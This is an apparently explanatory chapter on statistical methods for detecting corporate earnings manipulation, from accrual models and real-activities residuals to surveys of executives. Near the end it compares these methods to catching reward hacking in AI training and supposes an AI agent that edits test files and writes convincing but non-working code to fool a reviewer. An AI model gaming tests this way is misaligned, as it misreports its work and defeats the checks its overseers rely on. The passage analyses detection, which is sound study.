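Accounting researchers cannot observe the profit a company would have reported honestly, so they usually estimate it from the figures of similar businesses. They predict some part of the accounts from sales, assets and the like, subtract the prediction from the reported figure, and treat the difference, called the *residual*, as possible manipulation. The residual also includes everything else the prediction missed, and most disputes about these methods concern how much of it is not manipulation.

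### Predicting accruals

Accrual manipulation has to appear somewhere in accruals, the gap between profit and cash flow. Researchers can work out a firm's accruals for a year from its balance sheets and its depreciation charge:

TA = ΔCA − ΔCash − (ΔCL − ΔSTD) − Dep.

TA is total accruals, and Δ is the change over the year. CA is current assets, such as cash, inventory and unpaid customer bills. CL is current liabilities, the debts due within a year, and STD is the short-term borrowing included in CL. Dep is depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines.

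High accruals are not suspicious in themselves. A growing firm has more unpaid customer bills than a shrinking one, and a firm with many factories has more depreciation. Jones's 1991 model predicts accruals from these two facts:

TA/A = α₁(1/A) + α₂(ΔREV/A) + α₃(PPE/A) + ε.

Here A is total assets at the start of the year, ΔREV is the change in revenue, and PPE is property, plant and equipment before depreciation. Dividing by A makes large and small firms comparable. A regression finds the three α coefficients that best fit a set of years in which reporting was honest or ordinary. Researchers call the residual, ε, *discretionary accruals*. Jones fitted the model to each firm's earlier years. Later studies more often fit it to all the firms in one industry in one year.

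When a company books sales too early, its revenue rises, so the model predicts higher accruals and counts part of the inflation as normal. The *modified Jones model* therefore predicts accruals for the suspect year using ΔREV − ΔREC instead of ΔREV, where ΔREC is the change in unpaid customer bills. Nguyen and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of Accrual and Real Earnings Manipulation Models* that this amounts to treating all growth in credit sales as manipulation.

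Suppose the manufacturer from the opening example, whose profit rose to $13 million, began the year with $100 million of assets, including $50 million of plant. Its revenue grew from $120 million to $140 million. Unpaid customer bills grew by $6 million, inventory by $2 million and bills owed to suppliers by $4 million, and depreciation was $7 million. Accruals were then 6 + 2 − 4 − 7 = −$3 million.

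Roychowdhury fitted a version of the Jones model, with an added constant, to US firms from 1987 to 2001. With the average coefficients from those regressions, the prediction for the manufacturer is

−0.0311 − 0.3269/100 + 0.0490 × 0.20 − 0.0600 × 0.50 = −0.0546,

or −$5.5 million. Actual accruals were $2.5 million higher. The modified model subtracts the $6 million of new customer bills from revenue growth, which lowers the prediction to −$5.8 million and raises the residual to $2.8 million.

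In the example, the manager had inflated accruals by only $600,000. The other $1.9 million of the first residual came from causes other than manipulation, such as customers who took longer to pay than is usual in the industry. Errors of this size are normal. In Roychowdhury's regressions, the model explained an average of 28 percent of the variation in accruals.

### How much manipulation the models can detect

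A detection method can err by flagging an honest firm or by missing real manipulation. Its *power* is the probability that it detects manipulation that has occurred. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995) measured both kinds of error for five accrual models. They drew firms at random, added a known amount of manipulation to one year's accounts, and counted how often each model detected it.

Gow and Ding's online textbook chapter *Earnings management* repeats much of this exercise with 1,000 firms. With no manipulation added, a test that should wrongly detect inflated profit 5 percent of the time did so 7.8 percent of the time with the Jones model and 8.2 percent with the modified version. Part of the excess may come from a shortcut that ignores the extra uncertainty in predicting a new year. When manipulation was added, the tests generally detected it well under half the time unless it exceeded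 10 percent of the firm's assets.

Few managers inflate profit by that much. Gow and Ding discuss the eye-care company Bausch & Lomb, which shipped large quantities of contact lenses to distributors in the last two weeks of 1993. According to the SEC, the company overstated its profit for the year by at least $17.6 million, or 11 percent. Its total assets were about $2.5 billion, so the overstatement in this well-known case was 0.7 percent of assets. The manufacturer's $600,000 is 0.6 percent of its assets. In a survey, chief financial officers put the typical misrepresentation at about 10 cents per dollar of profit, which would be 1.3 percent of the manufacturer's assets.

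The models detect inflation better in groups of firms than in single firms. Nguyen and colleagues studied 19,424 annual reports from UK firms and added the same percentage of manipulation to 500 of them. The modified Jones model detected the average inflation once it reached 3 percent of assets. The residuals of single firms had a standard deviation of 32 percent of assets. Averaging over 500 firms divides that by the square root of 500, about 22, which leaves 1.4 percent. Inflation of 3 percent is therefore large enough to detect in the group's average but too small to detect in a single firm. A study can use such a model to show that firms with a certain motive inflate their profits on average, but rarely to show which firms did so.

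### When good performance looks like manipulation

Larger samples reduce random error, but not error that affects every firm in the group in the same direction. The most important such error comes from performance. When a firm's products suddenly sell well, its customers owe it more and it builds up stock to meet demand, and both raise its accruals beyond what an industry average predicts. In Roychowdhury's data, residual accruals correlated with profit at 0.42. A researcher who selects firms with high profits will therefore tend to find "manipulation" whether or not anyone manipulated. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found that all five of their models falsely indicated manipulation too often among firms with extreme performance.

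*Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* (Kothari, Leone and Wasley) recommends comparing each firm with another that performed about equally well. The match is usually the firm in the same industry and year with the closest return on assets, which is profit divided by total assets. The researcher then subtracts the match's residual from the firm's own. If the manufacturer's match had a residual of $1.9 million per $100 million of assets, the difference would be the $600,000 that the manager actually added.

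Partner firms are seldom that well matched. The partner's residual also has its own random error, and if the two errors are independent and equally large, the difference between the residuals has twice the variance of a single residual. A study then needs twice as many firms for the same precision. Matching also hides manipulation that the partner shares. If every highly profitable firm in an industry inflates its accruals by 1 percent of assets, the differences between matched firms' residuals average zero.

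Jennings, Kim and colleagues show in *Measurement error, fixed effects, and false positives in accounting research* that measurement error can create an apparent effect where none exists, although researchers often assume it only makes a real effect harder to see. Fixed effects, which give each firm or industry its own baseline in the regression, are a common precaution but can make this problem worse. They remove much of the genuine variation between firms and can leave a larger proportion of error in what remains.

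### Predicting cash flow, production and spending

Real activities manipulation leaves the bookkeeping correct, so Roychowdhury looked for it in operations. Three regressions, each with its own coefficients, predict cash flow from operations (CFO), production costs (PROD) and discretionary spending (DISEXP):

CFO/A = α₀ + α₁(1/A) + β₁(S/A) + β₂(ΔS/A) + ε

PROD/A = α₀ + α₁(1/A) + β₁(S/A) + β₂(ΔS/A) + β₃(ΔS₋₁/A) + ε

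DISEXP/A = α₀ + α₁(1/A) + β(S₋₁/A) + ε.

S and S₋₁ are sales this year and last year, and ΔS and ΔS₋₁ are the changes in sales in those years. Discretionary spending is the sum of research, advertising, and selling and administrative expenses. The model relates it to last year's sales because, if it used this year's, a manager who raised sales with discounts would appear to have cut spending.

Production costs are the cost of goods sold plus the increase in inventory. Overproduction raises this sum even though it lowers the reported cost of goods sold. In the earlier factory example, making 12,500 units instead of 10,000 lowered the cost of goods sold by $200,000. If materials and labor cost $40 per unit, the 2,500 unsold units add $300,000 to inventory, including their share of overhead. Production costs therefore rise by $100,000, the amount the factory spent on the extra units. Delaying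 the write-off of old stock, which is accrual manipulation, leaves the sum unchanged because it lowers the cost of goods sold and raises inventory by the same amount.

Discounts and overproduction should therefore produce unusually low cash flow and unusually high production costs for a given level of sales. Cuts in research or advertising should produce unusually low discretionary spending, but they raise cash flow, at least in the first year. So cash flow can move either way when a manager uses several of these methods.

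Suppose the manufacturer had production costs of $89 million and discretionary spending of $34 million, and its sales had grown by $10 million the year before. Roychowdhury's average coefficients give these results, in millions of dollars.

| | Predicted | Actual | Residual | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals (Jones model) | −5.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 | Possible accrual manipulation |
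| Cash flow from operations | 9.5 | 16.0 | +6.5 | No sign of discounts or overproduction |
| Production costs | 93.1 | 89.0 | −4.1 | No sign of discounts or overproduction |
| Discretionary spending | 37.1 | 34.0 | −3.1 | Possible cuts in useful spending |

The manager cancelled only $600,000 of useful research. The rest of the shortfall in spending may be because the firm sells to a few large customers and needs little advertising. Its better production line helps explain the high cash flow and low production costs.

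Many studies combine the three residuals into one index. Chi, Lisic and Pevzner (2011), in *Is Enhanced Audit Quality Associated with Greater Real Earnings Management?*, first standardize each residual, so that one unit means one standard deviation, and then calculate

index = −CFO residual + PROD residual − DISEXP residual.

A higher index is supposed to mean more real activities manipulation. With the standard deviations that Nguyen and colleagues found in the UK (30 percent of assets for cash flow, 41 percent for production costs and 54 percent for discretionary spending), the manufacturer's index is −0.22 − 0.10 + 0.06 = −0.26. By this measure, the manufacturer appears to manipulate less than the average firm, even though it cut useful research.

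The index may not even rise in response to the cut itself. Cutting research by 1 percent of assets raises the index by 0.018 through lower spending but lowers it by 0.033 through higher cash flow, so the index falls. With the standard deviations from a US sample, 52 percent for cash flow and 40 percent for spending, it would rise slightly. Whether the index registers the cut therefore depends on how noisy the two residuals are. Chi and colleagues report the three components alongside the index because the components carry more information.

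### Strategy or manipulation

All three regressions assume that firms in an industry with the same sales and assets would have the same costs if nobody manipulated anything. *Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2011) notes that accounting standards often cannot prevent real activities manipulation, because they cannot separate normal transactions from those a manager made only to affect the report. A regression is probably no better at separating them, since it has less information than the people who apply the standards.

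Srivastava (2019) argued that the regressions misclassify competitive strategy as manipulation and, as Nguyen and colleagues recount, found that the residuals were strongly related to future revenue growth. A young company that spends heavily on research to win a market has a positive spending residual. Since the residuals in each industry must average zero, an old company with an established brand has a negative residual and appears to be cutting useful spending. Among US companies in 2014, the most recently listed 25 percent spent about three times as much on research and on selling and administration, relative to assets, as the 25 percent listed longest. In repeated random samples of 100, the standard model indicated large cuts in selling and administrative spending 94 percent of the time for the longest-listed group and 1 percent of the time for the most recently listed group.

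These residuals also persist, which is another sign of trouble. A manager who cuts research to meet this year's target would presumably have to restore it later, so a normal or high residual should follow a low one. In the same US data, about two-thirds of a firm's residual for research carried over from one year to the next, as did about two-thirds of its residual for selling and administrative spending. This pattern fits a lasting way of doing business much better than a temporary cut to meet a target.

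Controlling for size, growth, past profitability, next year's revenue and the firm's own past spending removes most of this persistence. It can also remove real manipulation, because a firm that cuts useful research every year has low past spending, and the improved model then predicts the cuts. *A Simple Approach to Better Distinguish Real Earnings Manipulation from Strategy Changes* (Christensen, Huffman and colleagues, 2023) addresses the related problem of firms that change strategy. An earlier version of the paper reported that its measure outperformed the standard ones on every dimension tested, without needing a long history or later years' results.

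The estimate also depends on which firms are compared. Roychowdhury found that firms with very small profits, which are likely to have manipulated to avoid a loss, had discretionary spending that was lower than other firms' by 5.9 percent of assets. The difference shrank to 1.8 percent when the comparison included only firms whose profit or loss was within 7.5 percent of assets. Firms with small losses generally had less unusual figures, even though they faced worse conditions. This is the best evidence that the measures capture some manipulation, although the size of the effect remains uncertain.

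Cohen, Pandit and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Real Activity Management*, tested the measures on samples with known amounts of abnormal activity. The rate of false alarms often differed from the intended rate, especially among firms with extreme performance. Matching firms by performance generally brought the rate closer to the intended one, but neither the matched nor the unmatched measures were consistently better at detecting abnormal activity of 1 to 10 percent of assets. The researchers recommend reporting both.

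In the UK comparison, Nguyen and colleagues found that the real-activity models had less power than accrual models for manipulated revenue and discretionary expenses. The overproduction model seemed more sensitive, but it indicated overproduction of 3.4 percent of assets before the researchers added any. A random sample of 500 firms would show that much by chance about once in thirty draws, so this result alone does not establish a lasting bias. It shows why a high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Their test of price discounts is harder to interpret because it added equal amounts to sales and cash flow, as if the extra goods cost nothing to make. Roychowdhury argued that discounted sales bring in less cash than normal sales.

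These weaknesses affect comparisons between the two kinds of manipulation. If a study finds that accrual residuals fell while real-activity residuals rose, managers may have switched methods, or a change in the business may have affected the two models' residuals differently. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this problem may bias studies of switching.

### Waiting for accruals to reverse

A firm's later accounts can help separate inflation from ordinary differences between firms, because inflated accruals must reverse, while customers who pay slowly are likely to keep paying slowly. Dechow and colleagues based their 2012 test on this. A researcher who knows when the reversal should occur looks for a high residual in the suspect year and a low one in the reversal year, and tests the difference between them.

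If the manufacturer's customers are just as slow the next year, its residual will be 1.9 + 0.6 = $2.5 million in the first year and 1.9 − 0.6 = $1.3 million in the second. The difference is $1.2 million, and half of that is the $600,000 of manipulation. The $1.9 million cancels out, even though the researcher never learned what caused it.

Dechow and colleagues' method increased the power of the tests by around 40 percent, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A simple calculation suggests why. Using two years doubles the signal, from 0.6 to 1.2, but if each year's random errors are independent, the noise grows only by a factor of √2, or 1.41. The ratio of signal to noise therefore rises by 41 percent.

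The method depends on knowing when the manipulation reverses. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated manipulation that did not reverse in the following year, some models that assumed a next-year reversal had less power to detect it than simpler models. A manager can also hide the reversals by adding more each year. To keep reported profit $600,000 above the true figure, the manager must add $600,000 in the first year, $1.2 million in the second and $1.8 million in the third, because each addition must also offset the reversal of the previous year's addition. The reversals cause no drop in reported profit until the manager stops.

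Researchers have tried similar tests for real activities, counting a cut in spending as manipulation only if the firm later reverses it. But Ewert and Wagenhofer explain that real activities manipulation usually costs the firm cash and so does not fully reverse. Double-entry bookkeeping does not force a firm to restart a research project it has cancelled.

### Too many small profits

Researchers can also look for signs of inflated profit in a histogram of firms' profits, without modeling accruals or spending. If managers dislike reporting a loss, some firms that would have reported a small loss will report a small profit instead. The histogram should then have too few firms just below zero and too many just above it. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found this pattern and interpreted it as evidence that firms manage earnings to avoid losses.

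The size of the gap gives a rough count of the firms that turned a small loss into a small profit. Suppose a smooth curve through the rest of the histogram predicts 400 firms in each of the two intervals beside zero, but the data contain 300 with small losses and 500 with small profits. About 100 firms may have moved. The other 400 would have had small profits anyway, so a small profit is weak evidence that any particular firm inflated its results. The histogram also doesn't show whether the 100 firms booked sales early, cut research, or found a genuine saving in December.

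Durtschi and Easton (2005) replied that the gap could come from how researchers draw the histogram. To compare firms of different sizes, researchers had divided profit by the firm's stock market value, and investors value loss-making firms differently. If a firm with a $20 share price earns 5 cents per share and a firm with a $5 share price loses 5 cents per share, their scaled results are +0.25 percent and −1 percent. The loss is the same size as the profit but appears four times as far from zero, so a gap opens just below zero without any manipulation.

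Roychowdhury divided profit by total assets instead, and the jump at zero remained, so Durtschi and Easton's explanation cannot account for all of the jump. Another objection, from Beaver and colleagues (2004), would still apply when profit is divided by total assets. They argued that taxes shrink profits and that unusual losses vary more in size than unusual gains, so results would be uneven around zero even if all managers reported honestly. Bunching is good evidence that something happens at the target, but researchers need other evidence to establish what it is.

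### Profit before and after the audit

The most direct method compares a company's profit before and after its audit. Management drafts a profit figure, and the published figure includes any corrections the auditor insists on. Outsiders normally see only the published figure, but Lennox, Wu and Zhang were able to compare the two for companies in China. If the manufacturer's draft shows a profit of $13 million and the auditor requires it to deduct another $400,000 for unpaid bills, the published profit is $12.6 million and the adjustment is $400,000. The calculation doesn't use an industry average, so a firm's unusual strategy or performance does not distort it.

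The adjustment measures only what the auditor found and corrected. In this case, the auditor missed $200,000 of the $600,000. An adjustment of zero can mean honest accounts or a weak audit, and a positive adjustment may correct an innocent mistake. Adjustments are also hard to compare over time when audits improve. If inflation falls from $600,000 to $400,000 while the share that auditors catch rises from one-half to three-quarters, the average adjustment is $300,000 in both years. The adjustment also doesn't reveal the cancelled research, because the draft accounts already recorded it correctly.

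Physical records can provide a check that is independent of the accounts. *Detecting financial misreporting with real production activity*, a paper listed in MAAW's accounting bibliography, compares financial reports with electricity consumption. If a factory reports much higher output but uses no more electricity, it may have inflated its figures, or it may be using more efficient machines.

### Predicting fraud from past cases

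To predict fraud, researchers collect companies that regulators have already caught, add a much larger number with no known fraud, and train a statistical model to use financial statements to distinguish the two groups. Machine-learning models can use many more items and combinations of items than the Jones model, and researchers don't have to specify in advance what normal accruals look like.

Accounting researchers' main difficulty is that proven fraud is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 annual reports are fraudulent, and a model catches 70 percent of the frauds while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest reports. It flags 35 frauds and about 498 honest reports, so only about one flag in fifteen is right. If a stricter setting flags just 1 percent of the honest reports but catches only 30 percent of the frauds, still only about one flag in eight is right, and 35 of the 50 frauds go unnoticed.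 Investigators can use the flags to decide where to look first, but not to support an accusation.

A second difficulty is that the training cases may not represent all frauds. Dechow and coauthors (2011), who studied firms that the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts, warned that the SEC may prefer cases in which the share price fell quickly after the manipulation came to light, because investors' losses are then easier to identify. A model trained on such cases partly learns which frauds regulators pursue. Samples based on shareholder lawsuits or corrected accounts also have selection problems. In addition, some companies labeled honest in the data are undiscovered frauds, so some of the model's apparent false alarms may be correct, but researchers can't tell which.

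Test results can also overstate how well a model detects fraud. Many frauds last several years. If the training data include the first two years of one company's fraud and the test data include the next two, the model can succeed by recognizing the company. A fair test has to keep all the years of a fraud in either the training data or the test data, and train the model only on cases that regulators had made public by the time of the prediction.

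### What each method brings in from outside

The methods differ most in how much they use information from sources other than the manager. The table lists them in order of how much outside information they use, from least to most, and gives the nearest equivalent in AI training for each.

| Method | Information beyond the firm's own report for the year | Nearest counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
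| Bunching above a target | Other firms' reports, and an assumed smooth curve | Scores that cluster just above a pass mark; none for a simple pass/fail reward |
| Accrual and real-activity residuals | Other firms' reports, and a model of normal business | Comparing an agent's score with those of similar agents |
| Reversal of accruals | The same firm's later reports | None that bookkeeping guarantees |
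| Fraud prediction | Regulators' past decisions | A detector trained on rollouts that people have labeled as hacks |
| Physical records | Data such as electricity use | A record of the files an agent opened or changed |
| Pre-audit against audited profit | An independent check of the same accounts | Rescoring the same rollouts with a stricter verifier |

Residuals would have the same main flaw in AI training, because an agent that made a real breakthrough would also score far above its peers. A trained detector may work better for AI than for fraud if hacks are common. If 300 of 1,000 accepted rollouts were hacks, a detector with the first fraud model's error rates would flag 210 hacks and 35 correct programs, so six in seven flags would be right. If hacks were as rare as proven fraud, most flags would be false, as with fraud.

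Rescoring is the method most closely related to what developers want to know. It can also correct for more than an audit, which does not adjust profit for the cancelled research. A verifier with good held-out tests can reject both grader-directed output and measurement tampering, provided it makes no mistakes.

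## How managers divide their effort between operations and the books

Statistical models can suggest that a group of firms inflated its profits, but researchers can learn little from them about how a manager chooses between cutting research and changing an accounting estimate. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, asked managers directly, surveying 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewing another 20. They emailed the questionnaire to 3,174 members of an executives' organization and handed out paper copies at a New York conference in November 2003. About one in ten of the people they approached replied. Most of the results cover the 312 respondents whose companies were clearly public.

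### What executives would do to reach a target

The survey described a quarter that was about to end below the company's profit target. Executives then rated what their company might do within the accounting rules.

| Possible step | Type | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance | Operations | 80% | 11% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small loss of value | Operations | 55% | 24% |
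| Book revenue this quarter instead of next, if the rules allow either | Books | 40% | 38% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | Operations | 39% | 41% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier for expected costs | Books | 28% | 51% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | Books | 21% | 63% |
| Sell investments or assets to record a gain | Operations | 20% | 61% |
| Buy back the company's own shares | Operations | 12% | 69% |
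| Change accounting assumptions, for example about pensions | Books | 8% | 78% |

Executives rated operational steps higher than accounting ones on average, though they preferred booking revenue early to selling assets. Not all of the 80 percent who said they might cut spending were admitting they would harm the firm, because some advertising is wasteful and can be cut without loss. The 55 percent who said they might delay a project are better evidence of real activities manipulation, because that survey item mentioned a loss of value. All the answers concern a hypothetical quarter, so they do not show how many companies had made such cuts.

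One CFO preferred changing operations to adjusting the accounts because auditors can question a firm's accounting policies but cannot easily challenge operating decisions made in the ordinary course of business. Another said that using operations is harder because the CFO has to understand the whole business, and called accounting adjustments lazy. The survey came soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, so executives may have been avoiding accounting adjustments, or may only have been unwilling to admit to them.

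Graham and colleagues also asked about a project that would return 16 percent when the company's capital cost 12 percent. Accepting the project would lower the quarter's profit by 10 cents per share, and analysts expected $1.90 per share. If such a project costs $100 and pays back $116 after a year, the payment is worth $103.57 today, so a manager who rejects it gives up $3.57 of value.

| Profit per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of accepting it |
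|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The probability of accepting the project falls by 21 points when the project would make the company miss the forecast. If only reaching the target mattered, the probability should rise again in the last row, where the company will miss by 50 cents with or without the project. Yet only 12 percent of respondents were more willing to accept the project in that case than in the one above it. Executives apparently expect a larger miss to hurt more, so they have an incentive both to reach the target and to keep any miss small.

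Bonuses seem to be a minor part of the incentive to meet targets. While 86 percent of respondents agreed that meeting targets builds credibility with investors and 77 percent that it helps the management team's reputation, only 40 percent agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses. A manager's career can depend on reported profit even when a bonus does not, and one executive told the interviewers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." However, managers may find it easier to admit that they care about investors than about their own pay.

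### Operations first, books afterwards

In January, a manager can no longer cut December's advertising, but until the company publishes its accounts, the manager can still revise the estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management* (Zang, 2012) presents a statistical model of how managers choose between the two methods that includes this order.

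Relying only on accruals to meet an earnings target is risky. *Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management Activities around Seasoned Equity Offerings* (Cohen and Zarowin, 2008) points out that the shortfall may turn out to be larger than accruals can cover, and by then it is too late to change operations. A cautious manager therefore changes operations during the year and uses accruals to make up the difference.

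In the earlier example of a fixed target, a manager planned to close a gap of 6 units with 2 from operations and 4 from accruals. Suppose the 2 units are expected from a December promotion. If it brings in 3 instead, the manager needs only 3 from accruals, and if it brings in 1, the manager needs 5. Under linear pay with separate costs, the manager would choose 4 units of accruals however the promotion turned out. A manager who adjusts accruals to the results of operations is therefore probably aiming at a target.

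Zang studied 6,680 annual results from 1987 to 2008 in which a firm had met or narrowly beaten zero profit, the previous year's profit or the analysts' forecast. These firms were suspected of managing their earnings. Zang compared their abnormal accruals and operations with circumstances that should make one method less attractive. The results below come from a summary by Zang's university, HKUST. The last column gives the usual economic explanations.

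| Circumstance | Method firms used more | Why the other method costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Closer regulatory scrutiny | Operations | Regulators are more likely to challenge an estimate |
| Accrual manipulation in earlier years | Operations | Earlier inflation leaves less room for more |
| Short operating cycle (the time from buying materials to collecting payment) | Operations | Fewer unpaid bills and goods remain open to estimation |
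| Weak competitive position | Accruals | Lost customers are harder to win back |
| Poor financial health | Accruals | The firm cannot easily afford the lost value |
| Close attention from institutional investors, such as pension funds | Accruals | Expert owners may notice a harmful cut |
| High marginal tax rate | Accruals | Extra profit from operations is more likely to raise this year's tax bill |

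Zang also found that managers adjusted as the fixed-target example predicts. They used less accrual manipulation when operational changes raised profit more than expected, and more when the changes raised it less than expected. Zang concluded that managers treat the two methods as substitutes.

The choice of sample may account for part of this result. Suppose managers picked both amounts at random and independently. Among firms that started 6 units short and landed on the target, any firm with 4 units from operations must have 2 from accruals. The two amounts would look like substitutes even though no manager set one in response to the other. Real firms start at different distances from their targets, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. The evidence on costs is less vulnerable to this problem, because landing on a target does not explain why firms with short operating cycles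 rely more on operations.

Gao, Gao and Wang (2017), in *Trade-off between real activities earnings management and accrual-based manipulation*, found a partly similar pattern among Chinese listed companies from 2008 to 2012. Firms in less strict legal environments were more likely to use accruals, as the cost argument predicts. But firms with more debt used more real activities manipulation. High debt often goes with weak finances, so this is hard to reconcile with Zang's finding that financially weaker firms preferred accruals. Costs seem to matter in both countries, but the same circumstance may affect those costs differently in each.

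Li (2017), in *Is there a Trade-Off between Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management?*, questioned whether managers substitute one kind of earnings management for the other at all. The study covered 6,097 annual results from 1,089 US firms between 2005 and 2014. In years when stock and options made up 10 percentage points more of the chief executive's pay, abnormal accruals were larger by 0.16 percent of assets and the combined measure of real activities was higher by 2.1 percent of assets. Both effects are small, at a little over 1 percent of each measure's standard deviation. The second figure is much larger only because that measure varies more.

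Li called the two methods complements because both increased with stock-based pay. However, Li measured accruals by their absolute size, so the measure also counted estimates that lowered profit. Even without that problem, the finding would be compatible with Zang's, because Li examined changes in incentives while Zang examined differences in costs. In the small model of the manager, stronger incentives increase every method that has a separate cost, while raising the cost of one method can shift a manager who has a target toward another.

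### Share offerings and the years that follow

A company that sells new shares has a reason to report high profits just before the sale, because investors may then pay more for the shares. Cohen and Zarowin studied 1,511 such sales between 1987 and 2006 by US companies that were already public. They used regressions like Roychowdhury's to estimate normal levels of accruals, cash flow, production costs and spending.

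In the year of the offering, the median firm's accruals were higher than predicted by 1.5 percent of assets, or $1.8 million for a company with $119 million of assets, about the sample median. Its production costs were higher than predicted by 4.3 percent of assets ($5.1 million for the same company), while its cash flow was lower by 4.6 percent ($5.5 million) and its discretionary spending by 0.4 percent ($0.5 million). Manipulation would move all four measures in these directions.

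The production figure is the most suggestive, because it was slightly below the prediction in the years before and after the offering. Cash flow was low from two years before the offering until two years after, which could simply mean that growing firms sell shares because they need cash.

Firms with higher abnormal accruals tended to have lower cash flow (a correlation of −0.25) and lower discretionary spending (−0.18). Cohen and Zarowin take this as a sign that the same firms used both methods. But some of the first correlation is automatic, because accruals are profit minus cash flow, so anything that lowers cash flow without changing profit raises accruals by the same amount. Neither correlation shows that firms replaced one method with the other, since substitution would make the operations of firms with high accruals look more normal.

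Cohen and Zarowin then followed the firms' return on assets. The table gives the median difference from other firms in the same industry, in percentage points.

| Group | Offering year | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms with offerings | +3.1 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Quarter with the most extreme accruals | +3.6 | −2.3 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Quarter with the most extreme production costs | +2.7 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −1.9 |
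| Quarter with the most extreme combined real-activities measure | +1.9 | −2.1 | −1.7 | −1.1 |

After three years, the firms with extreme accruals were about level with the whole sample, as expected once the accruals had reversed. The firms with extreme production costs were still a percentage point behind. The difference is much smaller on the combined measure. In the published version, Cohen and Zarowin (2010) conclude that real activities manipulation caused a more severe decline than accrual manipulation. Kothari, Mizik and Roychowdhury (2016), in *Managing for the Moment*, also link real activities manipulation before an offering to poor results afterwards.

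Companies tend to sell shares after unusually good years, which seldom last, so some decline would follow even if every manager were honest. This does not explain why the firms with high production costs did worse than the rest, but falling demand might. When customers stop buying, a factory accumulates unsold goods, and its production costs look high relative to its sales. Its profits then fall in later years, even though the manager never overproduced on purpose.

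### Whether the operational changes do harm

Al-Shattarat and colleagues review several other studies that report worse results after real activities manipulation. Bhojraj and colleagues (2009) found poorer operating performance over three years among firms that had beaten analysts' forecasts. Mizik (2010) found weaker profits and stock returns after firms cut marketing and research to raise current profit. Eldenburg and colleagues (2011) found that real activities manipulation at California's non-profit hospitals was associated with worse later performance where managers' pay depended more on results.

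In *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance*, Gunny (2010) studied firms that just reached zero profit or the previous year's profit. Those with signs of real activities manipulation did better afterwards than firms without such signs, whether the latter missed the target or also just met it. This is consistent with the UK study by Al-Shattarat and colleagues, which found better results only when firms met a target.

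Selection could explain much of why firms that cut research to meet an earnings target later do better than firms that miss it, since managers may make such cuts only when the target is within reach. Suppose the target is $10 million. Firm A would earn $9 million, so its manager cancels $1 million of useful research and reports $10 million. The lost research costs the firm $1.2 million the next year. Firm B would earn $6 million, too little for a similar cut to close the gap, so its manager keeps the research. If nothing else changes, Firm A earns $7.8 million the next year and Firm B earns $6 million. Firm A earns $1.8 million more even though canceling the research reduced its earnings that year by $1.2 million.

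It is more informative to compare Firm A with firms that just met the target honestly. Firm C earns $10 million in both years without any manipulation, so it should do better than Firm A. If Firm A nevertheless does better, its manager may have known about a new product that would add, say, $4 million the next year and raise its profit to $11.8 million. That manager can bear the loss of some research. The manager may also want to meet this year's target to signal the good news to investors, which works if managers with poor prospects cannot bear the same loss. Either way, the later profit comes from the new product, not the cut.

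The cut itself could help only if reaching the target benefited the firm. In Graham and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of respondents agreed that meeting targets assures customers and suppliers that the business is stable. If suppliers offer Firm A better terms worth more than $1.2 million, the cut pays for itself. Gunny accepts both signalling and the benefits of reaching the target as explanations. It may also be that Firm A never cut anything useful. An efficient firm spends less than the regression predicts and also tends to earn more later.

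Beyer, Nabar and Rapley (2018) suggest that the conflicting studies describe different kinds of firms, some that signal good prospects and others that manipulate opportunistically. They propose distinguishing the two by how much outsiders know about the firm, how costly the manipulation is and how strongly managers need to meet short-term targets.

Managers' own answers are the most direct evidence that some changes do harm. In the survey, 78 percent said they would give up value to make profits smoother, though 52 percent would give up only a small amount, 24 percent a moderate amount and 2 percent a large amount. Many preferred this to the market's reaction to a disappointing result. Roychowdhury also found less real activities manipulation in firms with sophisticated investors, who would have little reason to discourage it if it raised long-run value. A small sacrifice is compatible with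 Gunny's results, because a healthy firm can lose a little value and still do better than its peers. But the average size of the harm is uncertain, and a firm's later profit doesn't reliably show whether a particular cut was a mistake.

### When false profits change hiring and investment

Besides changing operations to raise the reported figure, managers may change them to make a false figure believable. *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting* (Kedia and Philippon, 2009) describes a model in which investors can see a firm's hiring and investment as well as its reported profit. Suppose successful store chains open 20 shops a year. If a failing chain reports similar profits but opens none, investors will become suspicious. Its manager therefore opens shops too, even though the chain has no good use for them. In the model, the firm ends up larger than its business justifies.

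Kedia and Philippon's data fit this explanation. Firms hired and invested too much during periods of suspicious accounting, while their managers exercised stock options. After the misreporting came to light, the firms shed workers and capital. In an earlier version of the paper, Kedia and Philippon (2006) also reported that productivity then improved, which suggests that the expansion had been excessive.

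The expansion could also have come before the misreporting. An overconfident manager might expand too quickly, find that the new shops lose money and then falsify the accounts. The firm would still look too large during the misreporting and shrink afterwards. In either case, accrual manipulation accompanied waste in the business itself, so restating the profits would correct only part of the damage.

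This behavior does not fit the usual definition of real activities manipulation. Opening unnecessary shops can reduce reported profit in the short run, which increases the amount the manager has to invent. It also weakens checks based on physical records. A chain that really opens 20 shops will use more electricity, so its power bills will seem to support its claim of growth.

An AI agent could face similar pressure if a reviewer read both its program and the test results. Editing the test file would then earn the reward only if the program also looked plausible. Training could reinforce editing the tests and writing long, convincing programs that do not work, which would combine measurement tampering with grader-directed output.

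### When to expect a mixture

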